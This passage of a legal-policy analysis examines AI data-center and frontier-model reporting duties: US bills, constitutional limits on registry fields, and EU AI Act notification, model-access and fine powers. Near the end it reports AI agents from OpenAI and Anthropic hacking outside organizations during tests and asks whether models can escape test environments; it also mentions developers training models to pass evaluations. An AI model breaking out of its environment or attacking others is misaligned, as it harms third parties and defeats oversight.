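The federal bills on data centers would require disclosure, but none would require an operator to register with the government before a site begins operating.

| Bill | Sites covered | What they report | To whom, and what becomes public | Penalty | Status on December 5, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warner's Data Center Tax Accountability and Disclosure Act | 25 MW or more | Water, electricity, emissions, backup power, land use | Energy Department and Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which publish annual reports | Up to $50,000 a day if negligent, $100,000 if knowing | Introduced in July |
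| Vindman's Data Center Oversight Act | Existing and proposed data centers | Owners, energy, water, costs to utility customers, secrecy agreements | Energy Information Administration (EIA), which publishes the information | Up to $1 million a day | Introduced in October |
| Beyer and Barragán's AI Environmental Impacts Act | AI sites above 50 MW | Environmental impacts | EPA, which publishes all but confidential business information | No amount set | Introduced in June |

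Warner's bill would require the most technical detail, including monthly water use, long-term power contracts and the fuel stored for backup generators. This information would help local planners and emergency crews. But the fuel figures could also help a saboteur estimate how long a site could run without the grid, and there is little reason to publish them for each building.

The bill's penalties could punish honest mistakes. King & Spalding notes that an operator must estimate its first year's use before opening, and that the fines cover negligent errors. States could choose to receive the reports and impose fines themselves. The bill doesn't identify a federal agency to collect fines in the other states, so it's possible that nobody would.

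Representative Eugene Vindman's bill is aimed more directly at local disputes. *New bill would force large data centers to disclose power and water* (Edwards, 2026) reports that companies would have to reveal whether union workers helped build a site and whether it is within 1,000 feet of a school, hospital, national park or home. The ownership information required by the bill would be useful to a registry. The bill also differs from the survey the EIA proposed in November, whose results the agency would publish only as totals.

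Representatives Don Beyer and Nanette Barragán wrote the most lenient of the three bills. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Nanette Barragán Moves AI Data Center Reporting From Voluntary to Mandatory* (2026) explains that the EPA would first ask a company that missed the deadline to correct the problem, and could fine it only if the report was still missing six months later. A company that filed 30 days late would pay nothing, compared with up to $1.5 million for negligence under Warner's bill and up to $30 million under Vindman's. But the Beyer–Barragán bill counts a connected group of buildings as one site, which would make it harder for Corrie Hosting to avoid reporting by building several smaller halls.

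As described, the three bills would not require data centers to report their tenants' names or the speed of the chips. The public would learn a good deal about what data centers consume, but officials still couldn't use the reports to identify where anyone could train a frontier model.

A 2023 Texas law requires cryptocurrency mines that draw more than 75 MW to register with the state's utility commission, but it doesn't cover AI data centers that draw the same power. A 2025 Texas law requires customers seeking a new connection of 75 MW or more to tell the utility whether they have made a similar request elsewhere in the state, which helps planners avoid counting one project twice.

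All the federal bills will lapse when the new Congress begins in January 2027, so their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Democrats will then control the House, and Broadband Breakfast expects this to make compulsory data center reporting an active issue. But wide support doesn't guarantee passage. In September the House voted 417 to 3 for a bill to make state regulators consider charging large data centers for the grid upgrades they need. The bill stalled in the Senate, where 57 votes weren't enough to overcome a block.

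### What happens to confidentiality clauses

Operators often ask utilities and local officials to keep a project's details secret. Suppose Corrie's contract with its electric utility forbids both sides from revealing the site's power demand. If a new law required Corrie to report that figure, the utility might threaten to sue for breach of contract, or Corrie might use the clause as an excuse not to report it.

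Warner's bill would void such clauses where they restrict a required disclosure, and would override any state contract law that protects them. Corrie could then report its demand without fear of a lawsuit, and could not use the clause as an excuse to withhold it.

Negotiations would change well before the first report. The utility could no longer promise to keep the size of Corrie's power supply secret, so rival operators would learn how much power Corrie had secured. Other customers might ask for similar terms. Corrie would also want the utility to promise accurate meter readings by a fixed date, because Corrie could face the daily fine if the figures were wrong. King & Spalding advises companies to work out who holds each type of data and to write exceptions for required disclosures into utility agreements, leases and loan documents.

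Secrecy clauses would stay in force for information the bill doesn't require. Corrie could still promise Halden not to reveal who was renting the chips, since the bill doesn't require tenants' names. Vindman's milder bill would make companies disclose whether a site's owners had signed secrecy agreements with public officials. Residents who learned of an agreement could then ask their officials why they had signed it.

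### The voluntary alternative

The Trump administration has so far preferred voluntary cooperation to legal requirements. In early June 2026, Executive Order 14409 set up a framework in which developers can, but are not legally required to, submit certain frontier models for cybersecurity testing up to 30 days before release.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, followed on September 29. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for all AI, according to Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (November 2026). Reuters, in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026), reported that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by the end of January 2027.

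Voluntary testing reveals more than a form can, and it is easy to adapt. Officials can change the tests for each new model without writing a regulation, and they can start within weeks. A willing company might explain a strange result, lend its engineers or show officials a model it doesn't plan to release. Companies are likely to be less open when every answer could lead to a fine, because lawyers will check what the engineers write.

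But officials learn nothing about Halden if it ignores the accord, whereas under New York's law its absence from the list would itself be a violation. Companies can also leave a voluntary scheme when the results become embarrassing or a competitor refuses to join. Lying to federal officials is a crime even in a voluntary program, but declining to report is not.

Companies may also cooperate because they fear what officials will do if they refuse. In August, two months after the government imposed export controls on released models, Senator Mark Warner's office (2026) published a letter in which senators warned against "opaque, case-by-case restrictions" and asked for a clear public framework. Under a statute, every company could at least see what the law requires of it.

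Some leading AI companies have proposed a third arrangement, an industry body modeled on FINRA, which oversees American stockbrokers. FINRA is private, but federal law requires most brokers to join, so a true equivalent for AI would also need an act of Congress. For now, the most practical approach is probably to combine a short compulsory filing, so officials know which companies exist, with voluntary testing of what those companies build.

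### Could federal law displace the state duties?

Congress can override state law, but a president can't do it by order alone. The Trump administration has therefore tried to pressure the states. IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* describes an executive order that aimed to limit state AI laws through Justice Department lawsuits and cuts to federal broadband funding. New York enacted its AI safety bill anyway. To win a lawsuit, the Justice Department would need to show that the state law violates an existing federal law or constitutional rule, not just the administration's preference for voluntary testing.

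Congress came closer to overriding the states in June 2026, when Obernolte and Representative Lori Trahan released a draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. Roll Call reported that it would block state laws related to AI development for three years, an idea that had already brought Trahan significant criticism. In exchange, large developers would have to publish risk reports and, according to Cybersecurity Dive, hire federally certified auditors. That ban would probably cover SB 53's reports on internal models, but it would be much harder to apply to state rules on data centers' water or electricity use.

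If Congress created a federal registry without mentioning state law, the state reporting duties would probably survive. Courts can still find that a federal law displaces a state law when nobody can obey both, or when the state law obstructs Congress's purpose. Halden could send similar forms to the federal and New York governments, and filing twice would be more of an inconvenience than an obstruction. States would have more trouble defending a power to shut down a model that a federal agency had decided to leave running.

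California and New York have partly prepared for federal rules by letting officials accept compliance with an equivalent or stricter federal standard in place of the state's own incident reporting. The standard can come from a guidance document, so a state could accept one that is voluntary at the federal level. A company that chose to follow that standard would then violate state law if it failed to meet it.

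New York would still require copies of the federal reports. California's law has no such requirement, so the state's emergency office could approve a federal standard and then stop receiving incident reports. Neither substitute covers New York's filing rule, which would remain in force until Congress or the state legislature ended it.

California's SB 53 already overrides city and county rules adopted from 2025 onward on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk, according to CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025). This gives companies one set of rules within the state, and they want the same nationally.

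If Congress agreed to this, it would need to coordinate when state duties end and federal ones begin. Registration under the FRONTIER Act would begin a year after the bill became law. If Congress combined a similar delay with an immediate ban on state filing rules, New York would have to stop collecting statements months before the Commerce Department received its first one. Congress could avoid this gap by keeping each state duty in force until its federal replacement started.

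## Meeting constitutional limits in the United States

A statute gives officials the authority to ask, but a court can still block a reporting duty that violates the Constitution. The risk varies a great deal from one question to the next. Suppose a new law makes Halden AI fill in a form with six fields:

- owner and address: Halden's legal name, everyone who owns at least 5% of it, and an address for legal papers;
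- cluster location and size: Corrie Hosting's Ohio site and its 17,900 chips;
- planned training runs: the dates and expected compute of each large run in the next six months;
- safety-test results: the model's scores on specified tests, such as how much it helps someone who is trying to make a pathogen;
- training data: a description of its types, amounts and sources;
- the developer's own assessment of risk: how likely Halden thinks its model is to cause a catastrophe, and why.

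Governments have already asked for versions of all six kinds of information. New York's filing rule covers ownership; Biden's 2023 order covered clusters, training plans and test results; California's SB 53 covers risk assessments; and another California law, AB 2013, covers training data.

Companies would object mainly under the Fourth Amendment, which limits searches; the First, which protects the right to stay silent as well as to speak; and the Fifth, which covers self-incrimination and the taking of property.

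### Reports and inspections under the Fourth Amendment

The Fourth Amendment bans unreasonable searches, and a demand for a company's papers can count as a search. But courts are lenient when officials ask in writing and wait for an answer. In *United States v. Morton Salt* (1950), the Federal Trade Commission had required salt producers to report how they were complying with an earlier order about prices. The Supreme Court upheld the demand and set out a test that courts still use. The agency must have authority to ask, the demand must not be too indefinite, and the information must be reasonably relevant. The agency doesn't need to suspect the company of breaking the law.

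All six fields could pass this test if the statute is well drafted. Relevance depends on the registry's stated purpose, so if the purpose is only to identify developers, Halden could fairly object to questions about its training data. A form that lets officials add any question they like, as the 2024 BIS proposal did, could also be too indefinite.

*California Bankers Association v. Shultz* (1974) is closer to a registry, because it involved routine reports from a whole industry. Banks had to tell the Treasury about cash transactions above $10,000, whether or not anyone suspected a crime. The Court rejected the banks' Fourth Amendment claim, finding that the reports were limited in scope and related to a legitimate purpose. It didn't decide whether the reports violated customers' rights, because none of the customers who sued had shown that they made such transactions. Justice Lewis Powell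 warned in a separate opinion that much broader reporting would raise serious questions, since people's finances reveal their activities and beliefs.

A more recent ruling supports the owner field. In December 2025, the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the Corporate Transparency Act, which Congress passed to make companies report their owners to the Treasury. The Treasury had already exempted American companies by then, but the ruling still helps anyone drafting a similar requirement.

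Requiring customer lists is riskier. In 2018, New York City ordered home-rental platforms to hand over data on all their hosts every month. A federal judge blocked the rule before it took effect, finding that Airbnb and a competitor would probably win their Fourth Amendment claim. Corrie could cite that case if the form required a monthly list of every tenant. Its argument would be weaker if the form required only the names of tenants that rent enough chips to train a frontier model, because there would be few of them and nearly all would be companies. A registry that requires tenants' names should therefore set a high threshold.

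Businesses need more protection when the government inspects their records than when it requires them to file forms. Los Angeles required hotels to record their guests' details and show the register to any police officer who asked. An owner who refused could get six months in jail. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down the inspection rule 5–4 because owners had no chance to ask a neutral decision-maker to review the demand before facing punishment. The hotels hadn't challenged the duty to keep the register, and the Court left it in place.

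Suppose an inspector demands Corrie's tenant records and power logs on the spot. A law that punishes Corrie for refusing would have the same defect as the Los Angeles rule. Legislators could fix it by having the inspector issue a subpoena, which Corrie could contest before a judge or hearing officer. The Court noted that police who feared tampering could guard a hotel's register until the hearing, and inspectors could presumably do the same with Corrie's logs.

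Drafters shouldn't rely on courts treating data centers as a "closely regulated" industry, in which inspectors need neither a warrant nor prior review. The Court in *Patel* said it had recognized only four such industries: liquor sales, gun dealing, mining and automobile junkyards. It refused to add hotels, although cities had regulated them for centuries, and data centers have a much shorter history of regulation.

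### When a report becomes compelled speech

A reporting requirement compels a company to speak, so the First Amendment applies. How closely a court examines the requirement depends on what the company must disclose.

| Test | When courts usually apply it | What the government must show |
|---|---|---|
| *Zauderer* review | Factual, uncontroversial information about what a company sells | A reasonable connection to a legitimate interest, without an undue burden |
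| Intermediate scrutiny | Other commercial speech | The rule directly advances a substantial interest and is no broader than necessary |
| Exacting scrutiny | Lists of an organization's members or donors | A substantial connection to an important interest, with narrow tailoring |
| Strict scrutiny | Opinions and other noncommercial speech | A compelling interest, with narrow tailoring; governments usually lose |

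The test that is easiest for the government to meet comes from *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985). An Ohio lawyer had advertised that clients who lost their cases would owe no legal fees, without mentioning that they might still owe court costs. The Supreme Court let Ohio require him to disclose those costs, because a business has little constitutional interest in withholding accurate information about its own terms.

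*NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018) shows how a state's disclosure requirement can fall outside that rule. California required licensed pregnancy centers, many of which opposed abortion, to post a notice about free or low-cost state services that included abortion. The notice was factual, but the Court ruled that *Zauderer* didn't apply, because the services were the state's and the topic was highly controversial. Requiring Halden to report its chip count would be very different, but a law that made it tell customers about a government program to slow AI development would be much more like California's.

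Sending a report to an official doesn't automatically avoid the problem either. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, found that a state law probably violated the First Amendment by making social media companies report how they defined and moderated categories such as hate speech and disinformation. The companies would have sent the reports to the attorney general, who would have published them. The court reasoned that a company would have to reveal its opinions on politically charged subjects in categories chosen by the state. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology's *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2026) points out that the court also said a platform's existing terms of service might count as commercial speech.

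A year later, however, the Ninth Circuit upheld an Oregon law that makes drug companies report information about certain prices to a state agency (*Pharm. Research & Mfrs. of Am. v. Stolfi*, 2025). The agency publishes the reports but can withhold trade secrets. According to *What You Don't Know Can Hurt You*, a commentary on the case, the court would apply strict scrutiny to a report to government only if the report required a political or ideological statement, but the court left some doubt about which less demanding test applied otherwise. Judge Carlos Bea dissented on the speech claim because he thought the duty to explain pricing strategy compelled noncommercial speech.

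A factual report to an agency therefore has advantages over a published opinion. Halden doesn't have to take a position when it reports 17,900 chips, and it doesn't have to address the public if the agency keeps the number confidential. The agency can also check a chip count, but it can't verify whether Halden believes that its model has a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe.

Confidentiality does make the form harder to defend as a regulation of commercial speech. Courts often treat compelled disclosures as commercial speech because they help customers or investors make decisions, but a confidential form doesn't inform either group. Officials would need to rely instead on cases in which courts treat tax returns and similar filings as part of the ordinary operation of government. In *Full Value Advisors v. SEC* (2011), the federal appeals court in Washington rejected an investment manager's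 objection to reporting its stock holdings to the Securities and Exchange Commission, even in confidence. That case is probably the best precedent for keeping planned training runs on the form.

### Why the risk assessment is the weakest field

In November 2026, the Ninth Circuit distinguished between facts and predictions in *Chamber of Commerce v. Sanchez*, a case about two California climate laws. That distinction bears directly on the sixth field. SB 253 requires companies with more than $1 billion in annual revenue to report their greenhouse gas emissions. SB 261 requires companies with more than $500 million to report the financial risks climate change poses to them.

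The Ninth Circuit let California keep collecting figures on companies' own emissions and those from the electricity they buy. WilmerHale's *Ninth Circuit Allows SB 253 Scope 1 and 2 Reporting to Proceed* (2026) explains that the majority saw these as facts about each company's operations that mattered to investors. The judges applied intermediate scrutiny and credited studies in which compulsory reporting reduced emissions by about 7 to 8%. But they found all of SB 261 probably unconstitutional. It would require companies to predict future laws, lawsuits and damage to their reputations, and to judge how climate change should affect their strategy. According to Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026), the court considered these value-laden judgments on a politically contested subject and applied strict scrutiny.

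Much the same could be said of Halden's risk assessment, which would have to predict how criminals might use its model and whether safeguards would hold, a subject on which the field's leading researchers disagree. The state could reply that Halden would be describing the hazards of its own product, while SB 261 asked companies about the effects of a global problem, and that the assessment would stay confidential. Those distinctions are reasonable, and the ruling is only preliminary, but a California law that made developers publish an official estimate of catastrophic risk would now have a poor chance of surviving.

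The judges suggested that California could regulate emissions directly, as one less restrictive alternative. By the same logic, a state might be allowed to make Halden reduce a danger even if it can't make Halden publish an opinion about that danger. The First Amendment could thus lead legislators to choose licensing over reporting requirements, an awkward result for companies that oppose both.

A drafter can avoid most of this by asking what Halden did instead of what it thinks. The drafter could require Halden to report which tests it ran, the scores, and which safeguards it turned on afterward. The drafter could also require a confidential copy of any risk assessment Halden had already written for its own use. SB 53's internal risk summaries roughly follow the second approach, so they are probably safer than a new essay on questions chosen by the state. But some companies may stop writing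 assessments if they have to hand them over. A separate duty to run specified tests would reduce that incentive.

The judges in the climate ruling also found that California probably couldn't make companies report the emissions of their suppliers and customers, partly because they would have to rely on other people's data or on estimates. Corrie would have the same complaint if the form made it estimate what its tenants' models could do. It could much more easily report which tenants rented its chips and how many they used, because those facts are in its own accounts.

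If a court strikes down one field in a registry, the others could be lost too. The Ninth Circuit sent SB 253 back to the trial judge to decide whether the rest of the law can stand without the rule on suppliers and customers. If it can't, California could lose even the reports that the appeals court had just allowed. A registry statute should state that each field is severable, meaning that the others stay in force if a court strikes one down. Legislators should also make sure that the remaining fields form a usable registry by themselves, because a judge may not apply a severability clause if they don't.

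### Training data and safety tests

The first important ruling on an AI disclosure law concerns AB 2013, a California law that makes developers of generative AI systems publish a "high-level summary" of their training datasets. The summary must cover 12 topics, including the sources, the number of data points and whether the data includes copyrighted or personal information. xAI sued in a federal court in California, and in March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law while the case continues. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) reports the decision and quotes it at length.

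Bernal treated the summaries as commercial speech because they help people choose between models. For example, someone with a medical question might want to know whether a model was trained on medical data. He applied intermediate scrutiny and found that xAI hadn't shown it was likely to win, though he saw "a distinct possibility" that it would. Evidence later in the case might show that the summaries are of little use to consumers, or that the law requires more than necessary.

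Supporters of AB 2013 want the appeals court to use the easier *Zauderer* test. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology, a nonprofit that filed a brief on California's side, compares the summaries to the ingredient list on food. Bernal thought the law might pass that test but noted that the Supreme Court had rarely used it outside misleading advertising. In the climate case, the Ninth Circuit also used intermediate scrutiny, without deciding whether the easier test applied. California lost one argument in that case, that the reports would prevent misleading speech, because it hadn't shown that companies routinely misled anyone when they talked about the climate. A drafter should therefore plan for intermediate scrutiny and collect evidence that each field will be useful.

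xAI also argued that the law was too vague to obey. Bernal was unconvinced, because the list of topics made "high-level summary" clear enough even though the list wasn't complete. That is mildly reassuring for a registry whose form is likely to change, but a complete list would be safer still.

The appeal could change this. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that xAI asked the Ninth Circuit on November 18 to reverse Bernal and that the court had not published a decision by November 28. In the Oregon case, the drug industry's trade group, PhRMA (2026), has asked the Supreme Court to intervene. PhRMA objects that companies must explain their decisions as well as report prices, and argues that this information doesn't describe a product or the terms of a sale. Law360's *Justices Seek Solicitor General's Views On Drug Pricing Law* reports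 that the justices asked for the federal government's views in June. If they take the case and define commercial speech narrowly, the training-data field would be at greater legal risk than the chip count, especially if the state publishes the answers.

Safety-test results fall between the two extremes. A score on a specified test is a fact about Halden's product, but the choice of test can make it political. Measuring whether a model gives working instructions for a pathogen raises few problems of this kind. A test of whether it spreads "disinformation" requires someone to decide what counts, which would bring the form close to the law in *X Corp.*

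The form should also not make companies condemn themselves. In 2015, the appeals court in Washington struck down part of a rule that required some companies to state that their products had not been found to be "conflict free" because of minerals from central Africa. The judges objected to making a company confess moral responsibility for a war. If Halden's score exceeds a threshold, officials can call the model high-risk in their own report instead of requiring Halden to say it.

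### Owners, donors and leaked files

Owners' names are the safest item for a registry to require from an ordinary company, but *Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta* (2021) creates an exception. California required charities to give the state the names and addresses of their major donors, and promised to keep them confidential. Two conservative charities sued, arguing that their supporters feared harassment.

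The state's promise of confidentiality didn't help it much, because it had repeatedly exposed confidential documents. One of the charities found nearly 2,000 confidential donor lists on the attorney general's public website, including dozens discovered the day before trial. An expert witness could open hundreds of thousands of other confidential documents by changing one digit in a web address.

The Supreme Court ruled against California by six votes to three, mainly because collecting every donor's name in advance wasn't narrowly tailored to catching fraud, rather than because of the leaks. About 60,000 charities renewed their registrations each year, and the state hardly ever used the donor lists to begin an investigation. Collecting the lists in advance was convenient for officials, but they could have asked for a particular charity's list when they had a reason.

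The decision protects people's freedom to join and support groups that express views, so it would do little to shield investors who bought 5% of Halden to make money. A nonprofit AI laboratory that campaigns for or against regulation could make a much stronger claim on behalf of its donors. The form should therefore ask who owns or controls a developer, but not who donates to it. If officials later suspect that a foreign government is secretly funding a laboratory, they can subpoena its donor records.

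After this case, good security matters legally as well as administratively. A company challenging the form could cite earlier leaks to show that a promise of secrecy offers little protection. The agency would be wise to commission an outside test of its system before the first filing, and to avoid collecting sensitive information it has no plan to use.

### Registration as a confession

Under the Fifth Amendment, nobody can be forced to be a witness against themselves in a criminal case. In two 1968 cases, the Supreme Court ruled that people who claimed this privilege couldn't be punished for failing to register when registering could incriminate them. *Marchetti v. United States* concerned a federal law that required professional gamblers to register and pay a tax. Nearly every state banned most gambling, and tax officials had to give the registrants' names to prosecutors who asked. *Haynes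 v. United States* concerned a man with an unregistered sawed-off shotgun. The law's registration requirement applied mainly to people who had already broken gun laws.

These cases are a limited exception to the required-records rule, which comes from *Shapiro v. United States* (1948). The rule lets the government demand records, even incriminating ones, if it wants them mainly for regulation, the business would normally keep them, and they have some public character. A register of frontier developers would usually fall within the rule, because training a large model is a lawful business and Halden would keep records of its chips and training runs anyway.

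Halden couldn't use the privilege against self-incrimination anyway, because it doesn't protect corporations or most partnerships. Under *Braswell v. United States* (1988), an employee who holds company records must hand them over even if they incriminate that employee personally, although prosecutors can't tell the jury that the employee produced them. But an executive can refuse to write new answers that would be self-incriminating, and the company must then find someone else who can answer for it without that risk.

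The privilege matters most for a person working alone. If a state made it a crime to train a model on dangerous pathogens without a permit, and also required anyone who has such a model to register it, a researcher who built one at home without a permit would have to confess to the crime or commit another by staying silent. That is very close to the situation in *Haynes*. Congress solved the problem for guns by barring prosecutors from using registration information as evidence of earlier or simultaneous offenses, and the Supreme Court accepted the revised law in 1971. The same fix would work for models. It would also make the registry more useful, since people who fear prosecution rarely register.

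### Trade secrets as property

The Fifth Amendment also requires the government to pay for private property that it takes. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that this property can include trade secrets, which are valuable because competitors don't know them. Monsanto had to give the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) research on its pesticides before it could sell them. The EPA could then use the research to assess competitors' products, and could publish some of it.

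The outcome depended on the law in force when Monsanto submitted its research. Between 1972 and 1978, companies could mark research as a trade secret, and the statute barred the EPA from revealing it or using it for a competitor's application without permission. Monsanto had reasonably relied on that guarantee, so breaking it could be a taking. Monsanto had no takings claim for research it submitted before 1972, when there was no such guarantee, or after 1978, when companies had notice of how the EPA would use their research. The Court also refused to block the program, because Monsanto could seek compensation afterward.

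Suppose a company reports its training plans in 2027 under a law that guarantees confidentiality, and a new administration publishes them in 2030. The company could demand payment for the lost value. Its claim would be much weaker if the 2027 law had required the agency to publish all plans after two years. Legislators should therefore write any exceptions to confidentiality into the original statute, even though this will make companies more nervous about filing.

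A warning in the statute isn't a complete defense. The Court viewed Monsanto's later filings as part of an exchange in which the company received permission to sell a dangerous product. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), it refused to apply that reasoning to raisins, because selling them isn't a special benefit that the government can grant on the condition that people give up constitutional rights. Nobody knows whether a judge would treat permission to sell a frontier model as a special benefit, as with pesticides, or as ordinary commerce, as with raisins. Evidence that the model can help make weapons would support the comparison to pesticides.

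Requiring companies to publish details of their training data is the hardest case. In *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002), another federal appeals court struck down a Massachusetts law that made tobacco companies report each brand's ingredients, which they had kept secret for decades, and let the state publish them. If training data resembles an ingredient list, as AB 2013's supporters say, the comparison also helps xAI. xAI's motion included a takings claim based on its own circumstances, but the trial judge declined to block the law on that ground too.

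Drug companies had less success in Oregon, where the Ninth Circuit weighed the economic harm, the companies' reasonable expectations and the character of the government's action, and found that none supported a challenge to the law as a whole. Judge Bea agreed on this point because Oregon had long allowed officials to reveal trade secrets in the public interest, so companies couldn't reasonably expect absolute secrecy. A company could still bring its own challenge if the state published one of its secrets.

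A confidential filing is much safer from a takings challenge. In the *Full Value* case, the investment manager also claimed that reporting its holdings took its trade secrets, and the court rejected that claim for disclosure to the agency alone. By the same logic, if tax investigators later read Halden's training plans without showing them to a competitor, the plans would keep most of their commercial value, and a court would probably find no taking. Because the Takings Clause protects the value of trade secrets, it offers companies little protection against officials who use those secrets for a new purpose.

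### Ranking the six fields

The order below, from most to least legal risk, is a judgment based on rulings up to December 5, 2026. It assumes the form goes to an agency with clear statutory authority.

| Field | Legal risk | Strongest objection | How redrafting lowers the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own assessment of risk | High; very high if published | Compelled opinion on a contested subject | Ask for tests run and safeguards used, or a confidential copy of an existing assessment; make the field severable |
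| Training data | Medium; high if published in detail | Loss of trade secrets, and compelled speech | Ask for broad categories and ranges; keep details confidential; state any exceptions before companies file |
| Safety-test results | Low to medium | Politically contested tests, and trade secrets in the methods | Specify measurable tests; collect scores without labels such as "unsafe"; withhold dangerous details |
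| Planned training runs | Low to medium | Trade secrets, and self-incrimination for individuals | Limit the field to large runs; delay any publication; bar use of an individual's filing to prosecute earlier offenses |
| Cluster location and size | Low; medium with inspections or full customer lists | Unreasonable search | Ask only about large tenants; let operators contest an inspection before any penalty |
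| Owner and address | Low; high for lists of nonprofit donors | Freedom of association | Ask who owns or controls the developer; exclude donors and protect home addresses |

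## How the European Union, China and other governments compel reports

The European Union wrote reporting powers into a new law, the AI Act of 2024, whereas American officials have looked for them in existing laws about war production and foreign threats. The Act binds companies in all 27 member states without separate national statutes. Its scope clause, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), covers anyone who puts a general-purpose model on the European market, wherever they are based. Halden AI would therefore have to report to the EU once it sold access in Paris, even if it kept its model in Ohio.

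### Notifying the Commission of a powerful model

The Act's strictest rules for models apply to those with "systemic risk", which roughly means that they could do serious harm across the EU. A model qualifies if it has "high impact capabilities". Under Article 51, a model is presumed to have these once its training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP, so officials don't have to test it before they can regulate it.

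Article 51 of the *EU AI Act* also lets the European Commission, the EU's executive, bring a model under the rules by deciding that it has equivalent capabilities or impact, whatever its training compute. The Commission can do this on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel, which it says has 60 independent experts. A small distilled model with a dangerous skill could therefore be covered, but only after someone noticed it. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI laws up to June 2026 by the think tank CSIS, concludes that the EU covers more models and more kinds of harm than any American state.

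The European Commission's *Article 52* requires Halden to notify the Commission, without being asked, within two weeks of the day the model meets the compute threshold or the day "it becomes known that it will be met." The second date usually matters more because companies reserve chips and set budgets well before a large training run. If Halden plans to use 3 × 10^26 operations, it knows from the start that it will pass the 10^25 threshold, so it can't wait until training reaches that point to notify the Commission.

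This is earlier than the deadline in any of the American bills, but the notice may contain very little. Halden has to supply the information needed to show that the model meets the threshold, which could be just a compute estimate and the assumptions behind it.

Halden can also argue in its notice that the model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk despite its size. Halden has to prove this, and if the Commission isn't persuaded, the classification stands. If Halden sends no notice, the Commission can designate the model once it learns of the model. A developer whose model the Commission has designated can ask for a reassessment after six months, but must give new reasons.

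The Commission must publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date, while protecting trade secrets and other confidential business information. That exception could be important for notices sent at the planning stage, which may concern models that competitors have never heard of. If the Commission published such a model's name, competitors would learn that a large training run was coming.

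The procedure is notification rather than registration because Halden can keep training its model, and later sell it, without waiting for a reply, and the list is a by-product of these notifications. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains that the Commission may also update the compute threshold itself. Officials applying the FRONTIER Act, by contrast, could only raise theirs.

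### Information requests, model access and fines

Developers of new models have had to follow these rules since August 2, 2025, but for the first year the European Commission had no power to punish violations. Its AI Office, which supervises the largest models, relied on what it calls technical compliance dialogues. The Commission still describes these as its "first tool of choice", but since August 2, 2026 it has been able to demand information, require access to a model, order a company to reduce a risk, impose fines, and restrict or withdraw a model from the market. Models on sale before August 2025 have until August 2, 2027 to comply, according to the Commission.

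Article 91 of the EU AI Act requires the European Commission to state in each information request the legal basis, the purpose, the information it wants, the deadline, and the fines for a false or incomplete answer. The Commission may ask for documents that the Act already makes developers keep, and for anything else it needs to judge whether the developer is complying. This limit is tighter than the one in the 2024 BIS proposal, but the Commission can still ask about a wide range of subjects. Developers of systemic-risk models must assess and reduce those risks, so questions about security, testing or staff access can nearly always be tied to compliance.

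If the answers aren't enough, the AI Office can test the model. The European Commission's *Article 92* also allows tests to investigate systemic risks at EU level, and lets the Commission appoint outside experts to carry them out. Detailed rules, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), took effect on August 10, 2026. They let the Commission require access to source code, model weights and the infrastructure that hosts the model, even beyond the access the company's own employees have. The Commission can also make the company switch off any logging of the evaluators' activity where this is necessary to protect the evaluation.

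That last power has a good reason behind it, since a company that could watch the tests might train its model to pass them. But it also removes the company's best way to find out whether an evaluator had copied something without permission. The rules require outside experts to follow security protocols and keep information confidential, and Halden would have to trust them to comply.

The same rules let the Commission act before it formally opens a case. If there is an urgent risk of serious harm, it can order interim measures, such as keeping a model off the market, based on a preliminary finding that the developer broke the law. Halden doesn't need permission to launch its model, but the Commission can quickly stop sales.

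Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Under the European Commission's *Article 101*, this maximum applies to misleading answers as well as breaches of the main safety duties. A developer with turnover of €20 billion could be fined €600 million, while a year without a filing in New York would cost it $365,000. Before fining a company, the Commission must send it preliminary findings and, under the implementing rules, give it at least 21 days to respond. The company can then challenge the fine in the Court of Justice of the European Union, which may cancel, reduce or increase it.

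### The inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic

The Commission used its new powers within weeks. By September 9 it had asked some developers about cybersecurity, safety and copyright, according to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026). Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, didn't name them, but said some providers had received no request because they had already been in close dialogue with her officials.

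The best-known requests concern AI agents that hacked outside organizations during tests in the summer of 2026. OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, and Anthropic said that a Claude model had attacked three organizations. Both companies voluntarily gave documents to the AI Office. Officials found these insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report relayed in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). The topics Virkkunen described included whether developers run their models in environments the models can't escape. The Commission also wanted to know whether the agents had attacked any organizations in the EU.

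Stanciuc (2026) reported on December 6 that formal proceedings could open that month or in January (*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). A Commission spokesperson said only that officials were assessing the replies from OpenAI and Anthropic. The Commission had therefore not fined anyone over the incidents or accused either company of breaking the law.

Some lawyers argue that the AI Act does not cover either incident, because it exempts research, testing and development that take place before a model goes on the market. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) treats the inquiries as a test of whether the Act covers models that escape from a testing environment. According to Stanciuc, people familiar with the matter make the opposing argument that the hacks could amount to a failure of risk assessment during internal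 research.

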